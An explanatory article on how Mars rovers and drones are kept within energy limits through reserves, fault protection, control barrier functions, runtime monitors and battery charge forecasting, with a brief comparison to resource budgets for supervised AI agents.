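# How planetary rovers and drones stay within their energy limits, and what this offers for supervising AI agents

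## What an energy limit means for a robot that works alone

A planetary rover is a wheeled robot that explores the surface of another world, and a drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Both depend on a battery and can work for long stretches with nobody at the controls. If a rover's battery runs flat on Mars, the rover may never start again, because nobody can go there to recharge it. A multirotor drone falls if its battery runs out in flight. Space agencies, drone researchers and operators have decades of practice in keeping these machines within an energy limit, using reserves, planning software, automatic protection and human review. AI agents are general-purpose AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little step-by-step direction. They pose a similar problem because they use computing time and money, often with nobody watching each step.

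### Power, energy and charge

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. Power is measured in watts (W) and energy in watt-hours (Wh), so a 50 W heater that runs for two hours uses 100 Wh. A battery holds a limited amount of energy and can deliver only a limited amount of power. Its state of charge is the energy left in it, as a percentage of what it holds when full.

Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021, needs batteries because it sometimes uses far more power than its generator can produce. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built and operates the rover, reports on its page *Power* that the generator runs on heat from decaying plutonium, produced about 110 W at the start of the mission and loses a few percent a year. Demand can reach 900 W during science work, and two lithium-ion batteries supply the difference. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien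 and colleagues, 2024) equates about 1,000 Wh with nearly 40 percent of the rover's charge, so a full charge is roughly 2,500 Wh. With the generator running, that would last a little over three hours at peak demand.

A brownout is a drop in supply voltage that switches off or resets electronics. A nearly empty battery can cause one, and so can a command that turns on too much equipment at once, even with plenty of energy left. According to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, engineers fear a complete loss of power more than most faults because it also shuts down the main computer, so the software that would rescue the spacecraft cannot run. The power system therefore has to sense the drop and cut off non-essential equipment while the computer still has its memory.

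Operators stay clear of that point by keeping an energy reserve, which is energy they plan not to use, so that the machine can still reach safety if their estimates are wrong. Rover teams express this reserve as two numbers. One is a minimum state of charge, which the battery must stay above throughout a plan. The other is the handover state of charge, which the rover must have when one plan ends and the next begins. A plan that stays above the minimum can still end below the handover level, leaving the rover safe but with too little energy for the next day's work.

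### One sol, worked through

Take an imaginary rover with a steady 100 W supply and a 2,500 Wh battery. A sol, or Martian day, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes, so the supply yields about 2,470 Wh per sol. Suppose that the rover draws 50 W asleep, with its main computer off and a few heaters and background circuits running, and 300 W awake. If it is awake for t hours, it breaks even when

300t + 50(24.67 − t) = 2,470

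which gives t ≈ 4.9 hours. Each hour awake takes a net 200 Wh out of the battery and each hour asleep puts 50 Wh back, so an hour of work costs four hours of sleep.

*Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and Agrawal, 2020) notes that Perseverance uses more power than its generator supplies even when it is awake and idle, so its battery can charge only while it sleeps. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), the rover commonly naps throughout the sol (Martian day), and the team has to insert "recharge" sols when the battery is too low for the work they want to do.

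Even if the imaginary rover's energy use balances over a sol, its battery can run too low partway through. Spending all 4.9 hours awake in one stretch lowers the charge by about 40 percentage points. A rover that starts at 90 percent ends the stretch at 50, but one that starts at 60 ends at 20, which may be below the minimum. Each extra hour awake uses 250 Wh more than an hour asleep, or 10 points of charge, so a rover that overran by an hour every sol would go from 80 percent to 40 in four sols. As the generator ages, the time awake falls faster than the supply, because sleep still needs 50 W. A 3 percent fall in supply reduces the time awake by about 6 percent.

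### The price of caution

A team could avoid all this by planning very little, but a rover is expensive and wears out whether or not it works. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017), in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, measured how much capacity went unused on Curiosity, a NASA rover that landed in 2012. They examined three stretches of the mission sol by sol. For single-sol plans, Curiosity's team predicted that the rover would use 2,438 Wh on average, and it used 2,216. The difference would keep the imaginary rover awake for almost another hour. Over 19 sols at Pahrump Hills, the unused energy and idle time would have supported an estimated 72 more hours of work on the team's objectives. The estimates for the other two stretches were 62 and 69 hours.

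Excess caution about energy explains only part of that. Gaines and colleagues mainly blame waiting for decisions from Earth and planners' lack of time to fill plans that covered several sols. Conservative estimates added to the problem. Such estimates can also waste energy, because engineers allow extra time for each activity, and a rover that finishes early drains its battery if it stays awake until the allotted time is up. Half an hour of this uses 5 points of the imaginary rover's charge. According to JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA's Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025), engineers have since changed Curiosity's software so that the rover goes to sleep as soon as its tasks are done.

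Planners cannot just trim the margins, because their forecasts are poor. Gaines (2022), in *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner*, plotted Curiosity's predicted and actual state of charge at Pahrump Hills and found gaps of up to 20 points. The gaps came mostly from activities that ran shorter or longer than predicted and temperatures that changed how much heating the equipment needed. On a later sol, the forecast charge was below both the minimum and the handover level, so planners postponed emptying a rock sample from an instrument and cut back weather measurements. Given such large forecast errors, they could hardly have known whether these changes were necessary.

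### Drones cannot wait in the air

When it is unclear what a rover should do next, the rover can go to sleep. As long as its power source keeps working, it recharges while people decide. A drone can't save power by waiting in the air, because hovering takes about as much power as flying somewhere.

Suppose a small drone carries 60 Wh and draws 180 W in flight, enough for 20 minutes. It flies at 10 meters per second through the air and sets out with a wind of 5 meters per second behind it. After six minutes it has covered 5.4 km and still has 70 percent of its charge. But the flight back against the wind takes 18 minutes, and the drone has only enough charge for 14. It comes down more than a kilometer short. To get back, it needed to turn around by five minutes, with three quarters of its charge left, and even then it would have had no reserve.

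The safe level of charge for a drone depends on its location and the wind, and it changes from minute to minute. Manufacturers therefore program a failsafe, an automatic action such as returning home or landing when the drone crosses a limit. The failsafe has to work quickly and on the first try. Once a drone has landed, it can wait, much as a rover can. Ingenuity, the small helicopter that traveled to Mars with Perseverance, covered 17.7 km in 72 flights, an average of about 250 meters each, and recharged from a solar panel between flights.

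### Why people cannot steer on Mars

Drone pilots can often take over by radio, but the signal delay makes that impossible for a rover on Mars. NASA's *Mars Relay Network* gives the one-way signal time as about 3 minutes when Mars is closest and 22.4 minutes when it is farthest away. At the longest distance, a question and its answer take about 45 minutes to travel. The imaginary rover would lose 6 points of charge by staying awake for that time, and more while people on Earth decided how to reply.

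Contact is also intermittent. As Mars turns, a rover loses its line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day, and a fast direct link would need a large radio that uses a lot of power. Rovers therefore send most of their data through orbiters. *The History of the Use of Orbiter Relay at Mars* (Gladden and Waggoner, 2025) calls the period when an orbiter is in view an overflight, and the exchange of data during it a relay session. According to NASA, each of the three orbiters that regularly relay data makes two to four passes a day. A fourth, MAVEN, stopped communicating in December 2025, and NASA declared it lost in June 2026.

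These constraints produce a daily cycle. Gaines and colleagues describe how Curiosity receives a new plan at the start of its working day and carries it out in blocks, such as observations, then a drive, then pictures of the new surroundings. Each block contains spare time and ends with a cleanup command that stops anything still running, so a slow activity cannot take time from the next block. Later in the sol, an orbiter passes and the rover transmits its results. The team calls this relay "decisional" if the data will reach Earth before the next planning shift starts, because only those data can be used for the next plan. While the rover mostly sleeps, people check its condition, compare results with the plan, choose new activities, and write and test the commands. For Perseverance, they do much of this in COCPIT, a web application that checks a plan against constraints and models its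 power and data use, according to *COCPIT Mars Perseverance Rover*.

Engineers say "ground in the loop" when people on Earth must approve or command a step before it happens. *Calculation of Operations Efficiency Factors for Mars Surface Missions* (2014) applies the term to sols (Martian days) whose activities depend on decisions about the previous sol's results. The usual reason is driving, because after a drive the rover is among rocks that nobody has seen, and scientists cannot choose targets until the pictures arrive.

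Because a sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, those pictures arrive at shifting times of day on Earth, while most of the team works daytime hours. Gaines estimates that for Perseverance the data come too late for the next sol's plan between a third and half of the time. On Curiosity, 41 percent of sols were "restricted" for this reason, meaning that planners limited what the rover could do because they had to plan without the latest data. Planners usually respond by sending two or three sols of commands at once. Curiosity's two-sol plans called for 7 percent less energy per sol than its one-sol plans, and its three-sol plans called for 11 percent less. Perseverance's Onboard Planner, software that reschedules activities on the rover itself, is partly a response to this problem.

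About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, an alignment called solar conjunction, and teams stop sending commands because the Sun's outer atmosphere can garble radio signals. Roy Gladden, who managed the relay network, explained in JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019) that teams don't command the spacecraft "out of concern that they could act on a corrupted command". Thompson (2025), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762*, described how engineers prepared Curiosity for the pause from December 27, 2025 to January 20, 2026. They parked it on a ridge, restricted the use of its arm, and sent the plan for sols 4763 to 4787 a couple of weeks before the break began. The energy forecast had to hold for all 25 sols because engineers could not send corrections. Health reports usually keep arriving during conjunction, and JPL expected only two days of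 complete silence in 2023 (*NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*).

### Protection that acts without people

A plan can fail in the hours or weeks when nobody can intervene. Fault protection is the set of onboard monitors and pre-set responses that act without waiting for people when something goes wrong. One common response is safe mode, in which a spacecraft stops its work, saves power, stays warm and waits for commands. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a design guideline that draws on Voyager, Galileo and other missions, recommends automating a response only if people cannot practically provide it, or if it has to come within two weeks of detecting the fault. People should diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal work. The spacecraft should therefore be able to stay in a safe state for at least two weeks, though Curiosity's latest pause in commands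 lasted 24 days.

Two other devices guard against failures of the software itself. A watchdog timer is a countdown that forces a reset unless healthy software keeps restarting it. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a spacecraft that lacked one. The project had planned an independent watchdog but didn't have the resources to build it. After the upload of a new software release that omitted a fix for a faulty countdown timer, the thrusters kept firing past their shutdown time, and the mission ended. The second device, a runtime monitor, is a simple, separate checker that overrides a complex controller when a limit is near. On a drone, it might only compare the remaining charge with the charge needed to get home, even if the software that chooses the route is complex.

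The general question is how a machine can do useful work without exceeding a hard limit on something it consumes. For an AI agent, the limit is a resource budget, a cap on the tokens (the fragments of text that such models read and write), computing time, money or actions it may use. Its supervisors can raise this cap, whereas nobody can increase the capacity of a rover's battery on Mars. An agent waiting for approval generally uses little of its budget, so in that respect it is more like a sleeping rover than a hovering drone.

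Several kinds of evidence bear on that question. A mathematical proof can show that a controller never crosses its limit, but only for a model of the battery and its surroundings, and the real machine may behave differently. Ground and flight tests use real batteries, though usually only a few, in conditions the testers chose. Operating records cover years of real work, but the teams that built a system often write them, and they seldom show how another method would have performed. Mission statistics combine spacecraft that differ in design, age and distance from the Sun. Case reports explain single failures in detail but don't show how common such failures are. Drone accident reports have the same gap because they rarely include the number of successful flights. Experiments on AI agents can change one condition at a time, but they mostly use artificial tasks, and developers replace the models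 within months.

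## Theory: writing an energy limit into a controller

### The return condition

A machine that has to get back to a charger or a landing place is safe on energy as long as

energy left ≥ energy needed to reach safety from here + reserve

This is the return condition. The point of no return is the last point on a route where the condition holds. Past that point the machine has to use its reserve to get back, and farther on it can't get back at all.

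The energy a drone needs to get home is roughly the power it draws multiplied by the flight time, which depends on its speed over the ground. Take a drone with a 100 Wh battery that draws 200 W in cruise and flies at 15 meters per second (m/s) through the air. It is 5 km from home and keeps a 10 Wh reserve.

| Headwind on the way home | Flight time | Energy to return | With the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
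| None | 5.6 min | 18.5 Wh | 28.5 Wh |
| 5 m/s | 8.3 min | 27.8 Wh | 37.8 Wh |
| 10 m/s | 16.7 min | 55.6 Wh | 65.6 Wh |

Suppose the drone's failsafe sends it home at a fixed 30 percent of charge, which is 30 Wh. In still air it lands with 11.5 Wh left. Against a 5 m/s wind it lands with 2.2 Wh, having used most of its reserve. Against 10 m/s, 30 Wh lasts nine minutes, and the drone comes down 2.3 km short. A threshold of 66 percent would get it home, but on a calm day that threshold would also send the drone back from 500 meters away, where the return takes only 12 Wh including the reserve.

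Wind moves the point of no return as well. In still air, a fully charged drone flying straight out can go 12.2 km before it has to turn around, with 55 percent of its charge left. With a 10 m/s tailwind on the way out, it has to turn around at 6.8 km, after four and a half minutes, with 85 percent left. The tailwind doesn't make up for the headwind because the drone spends five times as long flying against the wind as with it.

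These figures assume a fixed airspeed, but a drone can use less energy by changing it. *Robust Energy-Aware Routing for Air-Ground Cooperative Multi-UAV Delivery in Wind-Uncertain Environments* (2026) shows that a headwind raises the energy used per kilometer most at low speeds, and that an intermediate speed uses the least. Against a 10 m/s headwind, raising the example drone's airspeed from 15 to 20 m/s doubles its ground speed, which saves energy unless the power it draws also doubles.

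### Control barrier functions

The return condition separates safe states from unsafe ones, but a controller also needs to know which commands will keep the machine in the safe ones. A control barrier function is a mathematical tool for working that out. The designer first writes a function h that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For energy, the natural choice is

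h = energy left − energy needed to return − reserve

If the example drone draws 200 W at any speed and the air is still, flying straight out lowers h by 6.7 Wh per minute, half because the battery drains and half because home gets farther away. Circling at a constant distance from home lowers h by 3.3 Wh per minute. Flying straight home leaves h unchanged, since the energy needed to get home falls as fast as the energy left in the battery.

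Next comes a condition on the rate of change:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. The fastest decline the condition allows is h(t) = h(0)e^(−γt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. If a machine starts with h above zero and always meets the condition, h stays on or above that curve, so the machine never crosses the limit.

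With γ set to 0.5 per minute, the drone may do anything when h is 20 Wh. At 13.3 Wh, it is just barely allowed to fly straight out at full speed. At 6.7 Wh, it may circle but not fly any farther out, and at 3.3 Wh it has to approach home at 7.5 m/s or more. At zero, it must fly straight home at full speed. A larger γ would let the drone keep working closer to the limit, with less room for error.

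The last step is a filter between the planner and the motors. At each moment it takes the planned command and finds the closest command that meets the condition. Usually the planned command already does, so the filter passes it on unchanged. If h is 3.3 Wh and the plan is to fly sideways at 12 m/s, the filter keeps the sideways motion and adds 7.5 m/s toward home. Finding the closest command is a quadratic program, a standard optimization problem that an onboard computer can solve many times a second. The planner doesn't need to account for the battery, so engineers can use the same filter with many planners.

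The example lets the drone change velocity instantly, but a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has limited acceleration. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) addresses this problem for obstacles. Acceleration affects position only through velocity, so the designer has to differentiate h twice before the command appears, and then impose a stricter condition that also covers how fast h is changing. The delay matters less for energy than for obstacles. A drone that can change its velocity by 3 m/s each second needs ten seconds to go from full speed outward to full speed homeward, which uses only about 0.6 Wh, but it would crash if there were a wall 20 meters ahead when it started to slow down.

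### What researchers have proved and tested

In *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) used barrier functions to keep robots working on a task for much longer than one battery charge. They modeled the environment as a field, such as sunlight or nearness to a charging pad, and a robot gains charge wherever the field is strong enough. Their barrier function h is positive while the charge is between a floor and a ceiling. To be cautious, they assumed that the battery always drains as fast as it would with the motors at full power. A real robot's battery usually drains more slowly, which adds to the safety margin.

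They tested the method on seven wheeled robots that spread out to watch over a floor of 4.5 by 3.5 meters with wireless chargers along one edge. The measured charge of all seven stayed within the limits, though they covered the floor less well while some were charging. Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe a similar test in their survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), with six robots that also had to avoid two other moving robots, but the batteries were simulated. Notomista and Egerstedt's theorem covers any controller that meets the rate condition, so it depends on the robot always having a command available that meets that condition. A robot that is too far from a charger, or too slow, may not have one.

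Several robots often have to take turns using one charger. Fouad and Beltrame (2021), in *Multi-robot energy autonomy with wind and constrained resources*, gave each robot its own minimum voltage and had the controller adjust these minimums so that the robots arrived at different times. Staying above an absolute lower bound took priority over taking turns. They also worked out how far apart the arrivals could be for a given number of robots. Their proof includes wind, but they assumed that the wind is known in advance and that a robot can push against it with unlimited force. The proof therefore doesn't cover a headwind that a drone can barely beat, which is the most dangerous case for a drone. They tested the method only in simulation.

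A robot in a maze can't drive home in a straight line, so *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame, 2023) calculates the energy needed to return along a route found by a path planner. As the robot explores, the planner repeatedly generates new routes home. The robot switches to a new route only if it has enough energy to follow it. Otherwise it keeps the old route and adds its latest movements to the start, so that it can always go back the way it came.

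Simulations in mazes compared the barrier method with fixed thresholds of 30, 50 and 60 percent, with 50 runs for each case. When the robots returned at 0.5 m/s, the barrier method covered 5 percent more area than the 50 percent threshold and 20 percent more than the 60 percent one. Neither of those thresholds ever broke the energy budget. The 30 percent threshold covered about 10 percent more area than the barrier method but broke the budget many times. When the robots returned at 0.1 m/s, the barrier method covered up to 24 percent less area than the thresholds, which broke the budget in most runs. So the barrier method had a modest advantage over a well-chosen threshold, and its main benefit was that nobody had to find the right threshold for each map and speed.

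In the same work, a real rover with a budget of about 1.9 Wh mapped a set of corridors and returned having used almost exactly that much. This is expected, because the method treats all energy above the limit as available for work. Any reserve therefore has to be kept out of the budget from the start.

*meSch* (Naveed, Dang and colleagues, 2024) checks whole flight plans instead of a rate of change. At regular intervals, each drone drafts a plan to continue its mission for two more seconds and then fly to the charger. It adopts the plan only if its charge would stay above the reserve throughout. Otherwise, it keeps the last plan that passed, which already ends at the charger. The paper proves by induction that the drone always has a safe plan, provided the first plan is safe and every replacement passes the check.

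A version of their scheduler that arranged turns at the charger but skipped the energy check broke the energy minimum four times in simulation, while the full version never did. Forty simulated drones returned to a fixed charger with about 3 percent of their charge. With a moving charger they returned with about 8 percent, because the software also reserved enough energy to reach the farthest point of the area where the charger was 95 percent likely to be. The team then flew three real quadrotors with a fixed charging station, and two with a rover as a moving station. The flights were indoors, with 17 cameras tracking the drones' positions, and the scheduler treated recharging as instantaneous.

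*Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control* (Niu, Nasif and Notomista, 2026) handles obstacles and energy together for a team of robots whose positions and movements are uncertain. The method estimates the energy needed to reach a charger only along paths that also satisfy the obstacle constraint. A planner that ignored this constraint could choose a route close to an obstacle, where the obstacle filter would block some of the commands needed to follow it. The paper tests the controller on four real robots with simulated batteries. The energy estimate is based on each robot's average motion, in which random errors cancel out, so it doesn't protect a robot when those errors make a particular trip use more energy than estimated.

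All the robot tests here were in laboratories or corridors, over short distances, and several used simulated batteries or battery swaps. The tests show that the calculations run fast enough on real machines and that the machines turn back when they should, but they provide little evidence about the effects of wind, cold or old batteries.

### A trusted fallback and a switch

Barrier functions require a mathematical model of how commands change the machine's state. Runtime assurance requires less knowledge of the main controller and can work even if nobody fully understands it. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s. An untrusted controller runs the machine, a simpler trusted controller serves as a fallback, and a runtime monitor switches between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a simple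 version of the switching rule. The monitor predicts the machine's state one step after the planned command. If that state is safe, the monitor lets the command through, and if not, it substitutes the fallback's command.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, sets out a practice of this kind for complex functions that are hard to certify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its fallback is always the same maneuver, a roll followed by a pull-up.

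On a drone, the monitor checks the return condition, and the fallback flies home or lands. The monitor has to step in early enough to allow for the time between checks. The example drone loses 6.7 Wh of margin for each minute it flies straight out, so a monitor that checked once a minute would have to step in while at least 6.7 Wh of margin remained. A monitor that checked every second would need only 0.1 Wh.

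The designer also has to decide when to give control back to the untrusted controller. If it took over as soon as the return condition held, a drone in gusty wind could turn for home and back out several times, using energy each time. *Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025) avoids this with three modes. A robot that has started to return keeps going until it reaches the charger, and stays there until its charge passes a set level.

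Simplex is appealing because engineers have to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the switch. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers need not verify the fallback in advance either, if the system checks its output while running. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlling simulated F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Naveed and colleagues' rule of keeping the last plan that passed applies the same idea to energy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex layer for machines that contain large AI models, because testing before deployment cannot cover every situation such a machine will face.

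Most of this research concerns immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead checks whether a high-level command would leave enough budget to finish the mission. Energy limits require this longer view because a command can be harmless for the next minute and still leave the vehicle without enough energy to return.

A separate monitor helps only if it doesn't share the main controller's mistakes. If both rely on the same battery gauge and it reads too high, both will overestimate the energy left. The fallback also has to work in the conditions that trigger it. A drone's flight home uses the most energy in strong wind, which is also when the drone is most likely to need to return.

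### Constraints and penalties

A designer can also discourage high energy use by adding an energy penalty. Many planners choose the action with the best total score, and learning systems train to maximize a similar score, called a reward. The penalty subtracts points for a low battery, but enough points from something else can offset it.

Suppose a survey drone earns one point per photograph and loses two points for each watt-hour it takes from its reserve. A site that offers 30 photographs and takes 10 Wh from the reserve is worth a net 10 points, so the drone goes. If the designer doubles the penalty, the drone skips that site but still goes to one that offers 50 photographs for the same energy. A hard constraint against using the reserve rules out both sites, however many photographs they offer.

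A huge penalty for losing the drone has the same weakness, because the planner multiplies it by a probability. If a lost drone costs 10,000 points, a site worth 30 points justifies any risk of loss below 0.3 percent. An operator might accept that risk, for instance when searching for a missing person, but should choose it deliberately rather than let it follow from the points assigned to a photograph.

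Keeping energy use low doesn't guarantee staying within a limit, either. In simulations for *Robust Energy-Aware Routing for Air-Ground Cooperative Multi-UAV Delivery in Wind-Uncertain Environments*, a planner that only minimized energy at each step failed more than 67 percent of missions when battery capacity was low and the wind was uncertain.

With penalties, the optimization always produces an answer, which is a practical advantage. If no command satisfies a hard constraint, the optimization has no solution, so the designer must decide beforehand what the machine does in that case. Many systems therefore use both. Notomista and Egerstedt made the minimum charge a hard constraint but used a penalty to favor charging fully before leaving, since leaving early wastes time without endangering the robot. In *Energy Aware and Safe Path Planning for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), a drone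 starts its return when its battery falls to a limit based on an overestimate of the distance home. During the return, the planner penalizes distance from home more heavily as the battery drains, and balances this penalty against its other objectives.

### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees assume the state of charge is known, but a drone can only estimate it from measurements such as voltage and current. They also depend on a model of power use, a limit on how bad conditions can get, and a charger that the machine can reach and use.

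A change in the wind can break one of these assumptions. Suppose the example drone is 5 km from home in still air, with h at 5 Wh. If a 5 m/s headwind starts, the return takes 9.3 Wh more and h drops to −4.3 Wh. The filter worked correctly, but the drone can now get home only by using part of its reserve. The designer could prevent this by always calculating h as if the drone would face that headwind on the way back. On a calm day, this would cut the drone's farthest turning point from 12.2 km to 9.7 km.

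Errors in the power model can make the controller unstable. Fouad and colleagues designed a controller that moves a target point toward the charger as the robot's energy runs down, and the robot follows that point. If the robot uses more power than the model predicts, the target moves faster, so the robot speeds up and uses even more power. They calculated how large the error can be before the robot's speed no longer settles. Choosing a slower return speed allows for a larger error.

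Many disturbances have no useful worst case. A drone that had to allow for the strongest gust on record might never take off. A chance constraint instead allows a small probability of running out of energy that the operator accepts, such as 1 percent on each trip. If the energy needed to return follows a bell curve with an average of 27.8 Wh and a standard deviation of 4 Wh, the drone should start back with at least 37.1 Wh for a 1 percent risk, or 40.2 Wh for 0.1 percent.

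*Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a drone that recharges on a ground vehicle. The method selects when and where the two meet to minimize the drone's expected travel time while keeping its risk of running out of energy below the chosen tolerance.

If a drone has an independent 1 percent chance of running out of energy on each trip, it has a 63 percent chance of running out at least once in 100 trips. *Risk-aware Resource Allocation for Multiple UAVs-UGVs Recharging Rendezvous* (2022) therefore sets the tolerance for a whole group of drones, as the probability that none of them runs out. Drones in the same area also face the same wind, so several may run short together.

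*Energy-Aware Wind-Resilient Routing for Truck-Assisted Multi-UAV Delivery under Wind Uncertainty* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a route planner that keeps a basic reserve of 10 Wh and adds to it when the wind forecast or the charge estimate is less certain. In simulated deliveries using wind records from a weather station, a planner that ignored wind left drones without enough energy to return in 19.6 percent of missions. One that updated its route with the latest wind estimate, but had no margin for error, failed this way in 8.7 percent. The planner with the adjustable margin did so in 2.8 percent, and in about another 11 percent its drones abandoned the delivery while they could still get back. The model leaves out sudden strong gusts and battery aging, so the risk in real flights could be higher.

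## Ground and flight tests: predicting when a drone's battery will run out

An energy-limiting controller relies on an estimate of the battery's charge, which is hard to get right. Unlike a fuel tank, a battery loses capacity as it ages, and its voltage, the easiest thing to measure, depends on how hard the motors are working at that moment. Since 2010, NASA researchers have worked on software that predicts when a drone's battery will run low, testing it first on a model airplane and later on two large multirotors.

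### Why voltage misleads

*Performance of Two Battery Prognostic Applications used by Two Octocopters* (Hogge, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) divides a steady discharge into three stages. The voltage drops at takeoff, when the motors start to draw current. It then declines slowly and almost evenly for most of the flight. Once about 90 percent of the charge is gone, the voltage falls steeply. On the slow part of the curve, a small error in voltage leads to a large error in the estimated charge. By the time the voltage is falling steeply, the drone has little time left to land.

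The voltage drop at takeoff comes from the battery's internal resistance. A six-cell pack might read about 25 V when full and 18 V when empty. If its resistance were 0.015 ohms, the roughly 57 A that one of NASA's octocopters (eight-rotor drones) drew in flight would lower its voltage by 0.9 V, about an eighth of that range. An alarm set to a fixed voltage could therefore go off during a hard climb with plenty of charge left. Lowering the setting to prevent that might make the alarm come too late in gentle flight.

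Voltage also lags behind charge because it depends on conditions at the surface of the electrodes, which take time to even out with the rest of the battery. After a rest, the voltage settles at a level that corresponds closely to the charge. The researchers therefore let the batteries rest for 20 minutes to an hour after a test before measuring how much charge was left.

As the voltage falls, a drone also uses up charge faster. Power is voltage times current, so a drone that needs 1,200 W draws 50 A at 24 V but 60 A at 20 V. Even with a perfect charge reading, the pilot couldn't know how long the drone can stay up, because that depends on the maneuvers still to come.

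### From a reading to a forecast

The software starts with a model of the battery. *Verification of Prognostic Algorithms to Predict Remaining Flying Time* (Hogge, Bole and colleagues, 2018) represents the battery as an imaginary circuit. A large capacitor stands for the main store of charge, and smaller capacitors and resistors reproduce the way the voltage sags and recovers. To calculate each pack's capacity, the researchers discharged it over about 50 hours, so slowly that the sag hardly mattered. They found the values for the other parts of the circuit by discharging a sample pack in short bursts of high current.

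Next, the software estimates the charge in the real battery with a Kalman filter, which uses both current and voltage. The filter calculates what the voltage should be for the estimated charge and the measured current, and lowers the charge estimate if the real voltage is lower. The size of the correction depends on how much random error the designer expects in the model and the sensors. If the software only subtracted the charge used from a full battery, an error in the starting charge or the current sensor would affect the whole flight.

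An ordinary Kalman filter assumes straight-line relationships, which a battery doesn't have. The unscented Kalman filter instead runs a few carefully chosen charge values through the battery model and calculates the average and spread of the results. A particle filter does this with random samples, but needs about ten times as many. Goebel, Gorospe and colleagues explain in *Health Monitoring and Prognostics for More Electric Aircrafts* that NASA chose the unscented filter because it was easy to tune and needed little computing.

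The software then has to estimate the future load. The flight plan lists a series of airspeeds and how long to hold each one, and a model of the aircraft's drag converts these into power. In earlier flights, the actual power mostly stayed within 30 percent of the average. If the battery would reach its limit in 10 minutes at the average load, it would reach it in about 7.7 minutes at a load 30 percent higher and about 14.3 minutes at a load 30 percent lower.

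Three simulations are enough to cover this range. The researchers treated all loads within 30 percent of the average as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 30/√3, or 17.3 percent. With their settings, the unscented method uses the average load and the two loads √3 standard deviations away from it, which are the ends of the range. The software simulates each load until the battery reaches its limit, giving an earliest, a middle and a latest time. It repeats the forecast throughout the flight.

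A fault can add a load that isn't in the flight plan. The software checks for such a load by comparing the current leaving the battery with the current reaching the motors. If the two differ, something else is using power, and the software estimates this extra load and includes it in the next forecast.

### Working backward from the landing

The model airplane was a one-third-scale Edge 540, an aerobatic plane, with four battery packs and two electric motors driving one propeller. NASA's Langley Research Center set a minimum charge of 30 percent and considered flying below it high-risk. That left enough energy for a pilot to abandon two landing attempts and still land, without overloading or overheating the batteries. This is the return condition, except that the reserved energy is for those maneuvers instead of a flight home.

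The 30 percent figure first came from the operators' experience. After the aircraft overran on one landing, the team measured on the ground how much energy two repeated attempts would take, and confirmed the figure. Whether 30 percent is enough still depends on the battery's age. When the gauge reads 30 percent, a pack that has lost 20 percent of its capacity holds only 24 percent of its original full charge, but an aborted landing takes as much energy as it would with a new pack.

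The pilot also needed time to prepare, so the team added an alarm set for two minutes before the charge was predicted to reach 30 percent. The alarm had to sound at least two minutes before the charge estimate fell below 30 percent in at least 90 percent of test runs, and no more than three minutes before in at least 90 percent of runs. A late alarm could leave too little energy to land safely. An early one wastes flying time and adds some danger, because shorter flights mean more takeoffs and landings for the same amount of work.

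Under these rules, the alarm was checked against the software's own charge estimate, so an error in that estimate wouldn't show up. The team also required the estimate at the end of a run to be within 5 percent of the charge calculated from the battery's voltage after it had rested, again in 90 percent of cases. The tests had to include at least 20 runs, and pilots were to avoid climbing significantly after the alarm.

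### Running the batteries down on the ground

For the ground tests, the team anchored the airplane to the wall of a test chamber with a steel cable. An operator in another room controlled the throttle by radio, matching the propeller speeds in a flight plan, until the weakest battery showed 28 percent. No pilot could safely do this repeatedly in the air. In some runs, a bank of resistors switched on partway through to simulate a fault that drained extra power.

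*Verification of a Remaining Flying Time Prediction System for Small Electric Aircraft* (Hogge, Bole and colleagues, 2015) reported that only one alarm in 26 runs fell outside the limits. Only one of the 104 charge estimates, four for each run, was off by more than 5 percent. But the team later found that some of the battery capacities in the software were wrong because it had calculated them from the high-current chamber runs instead of slow laboratory discharges.

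The 2018 paper corrected the capacities and added ten runs made a year later. By then the batteries had aged, and the year-old capacity figures were too high. Suppose the software assumes that a battery holds 100 units of charge when it really holds 90. After the drone has used 70 units, software that only counted the charge used would show 30 percent left, but the battery would really have 20 of its 90 units, or 22 percent. The voltage corrections reduce this error, but with the old figures some of the alarms in the new runs still came late.

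With updated capacities, the results for all 36 runs were as follows.

| Requirement | Result | Met in 90 percent of cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm no later than two minutes before the floor | 1 of 36 late | Yes |
| Alarm no earlier than three minutes before the floor | 13 of 36 too early | No |
| Charge estimate within 5 percent | 4 of 144 outside | Yes |

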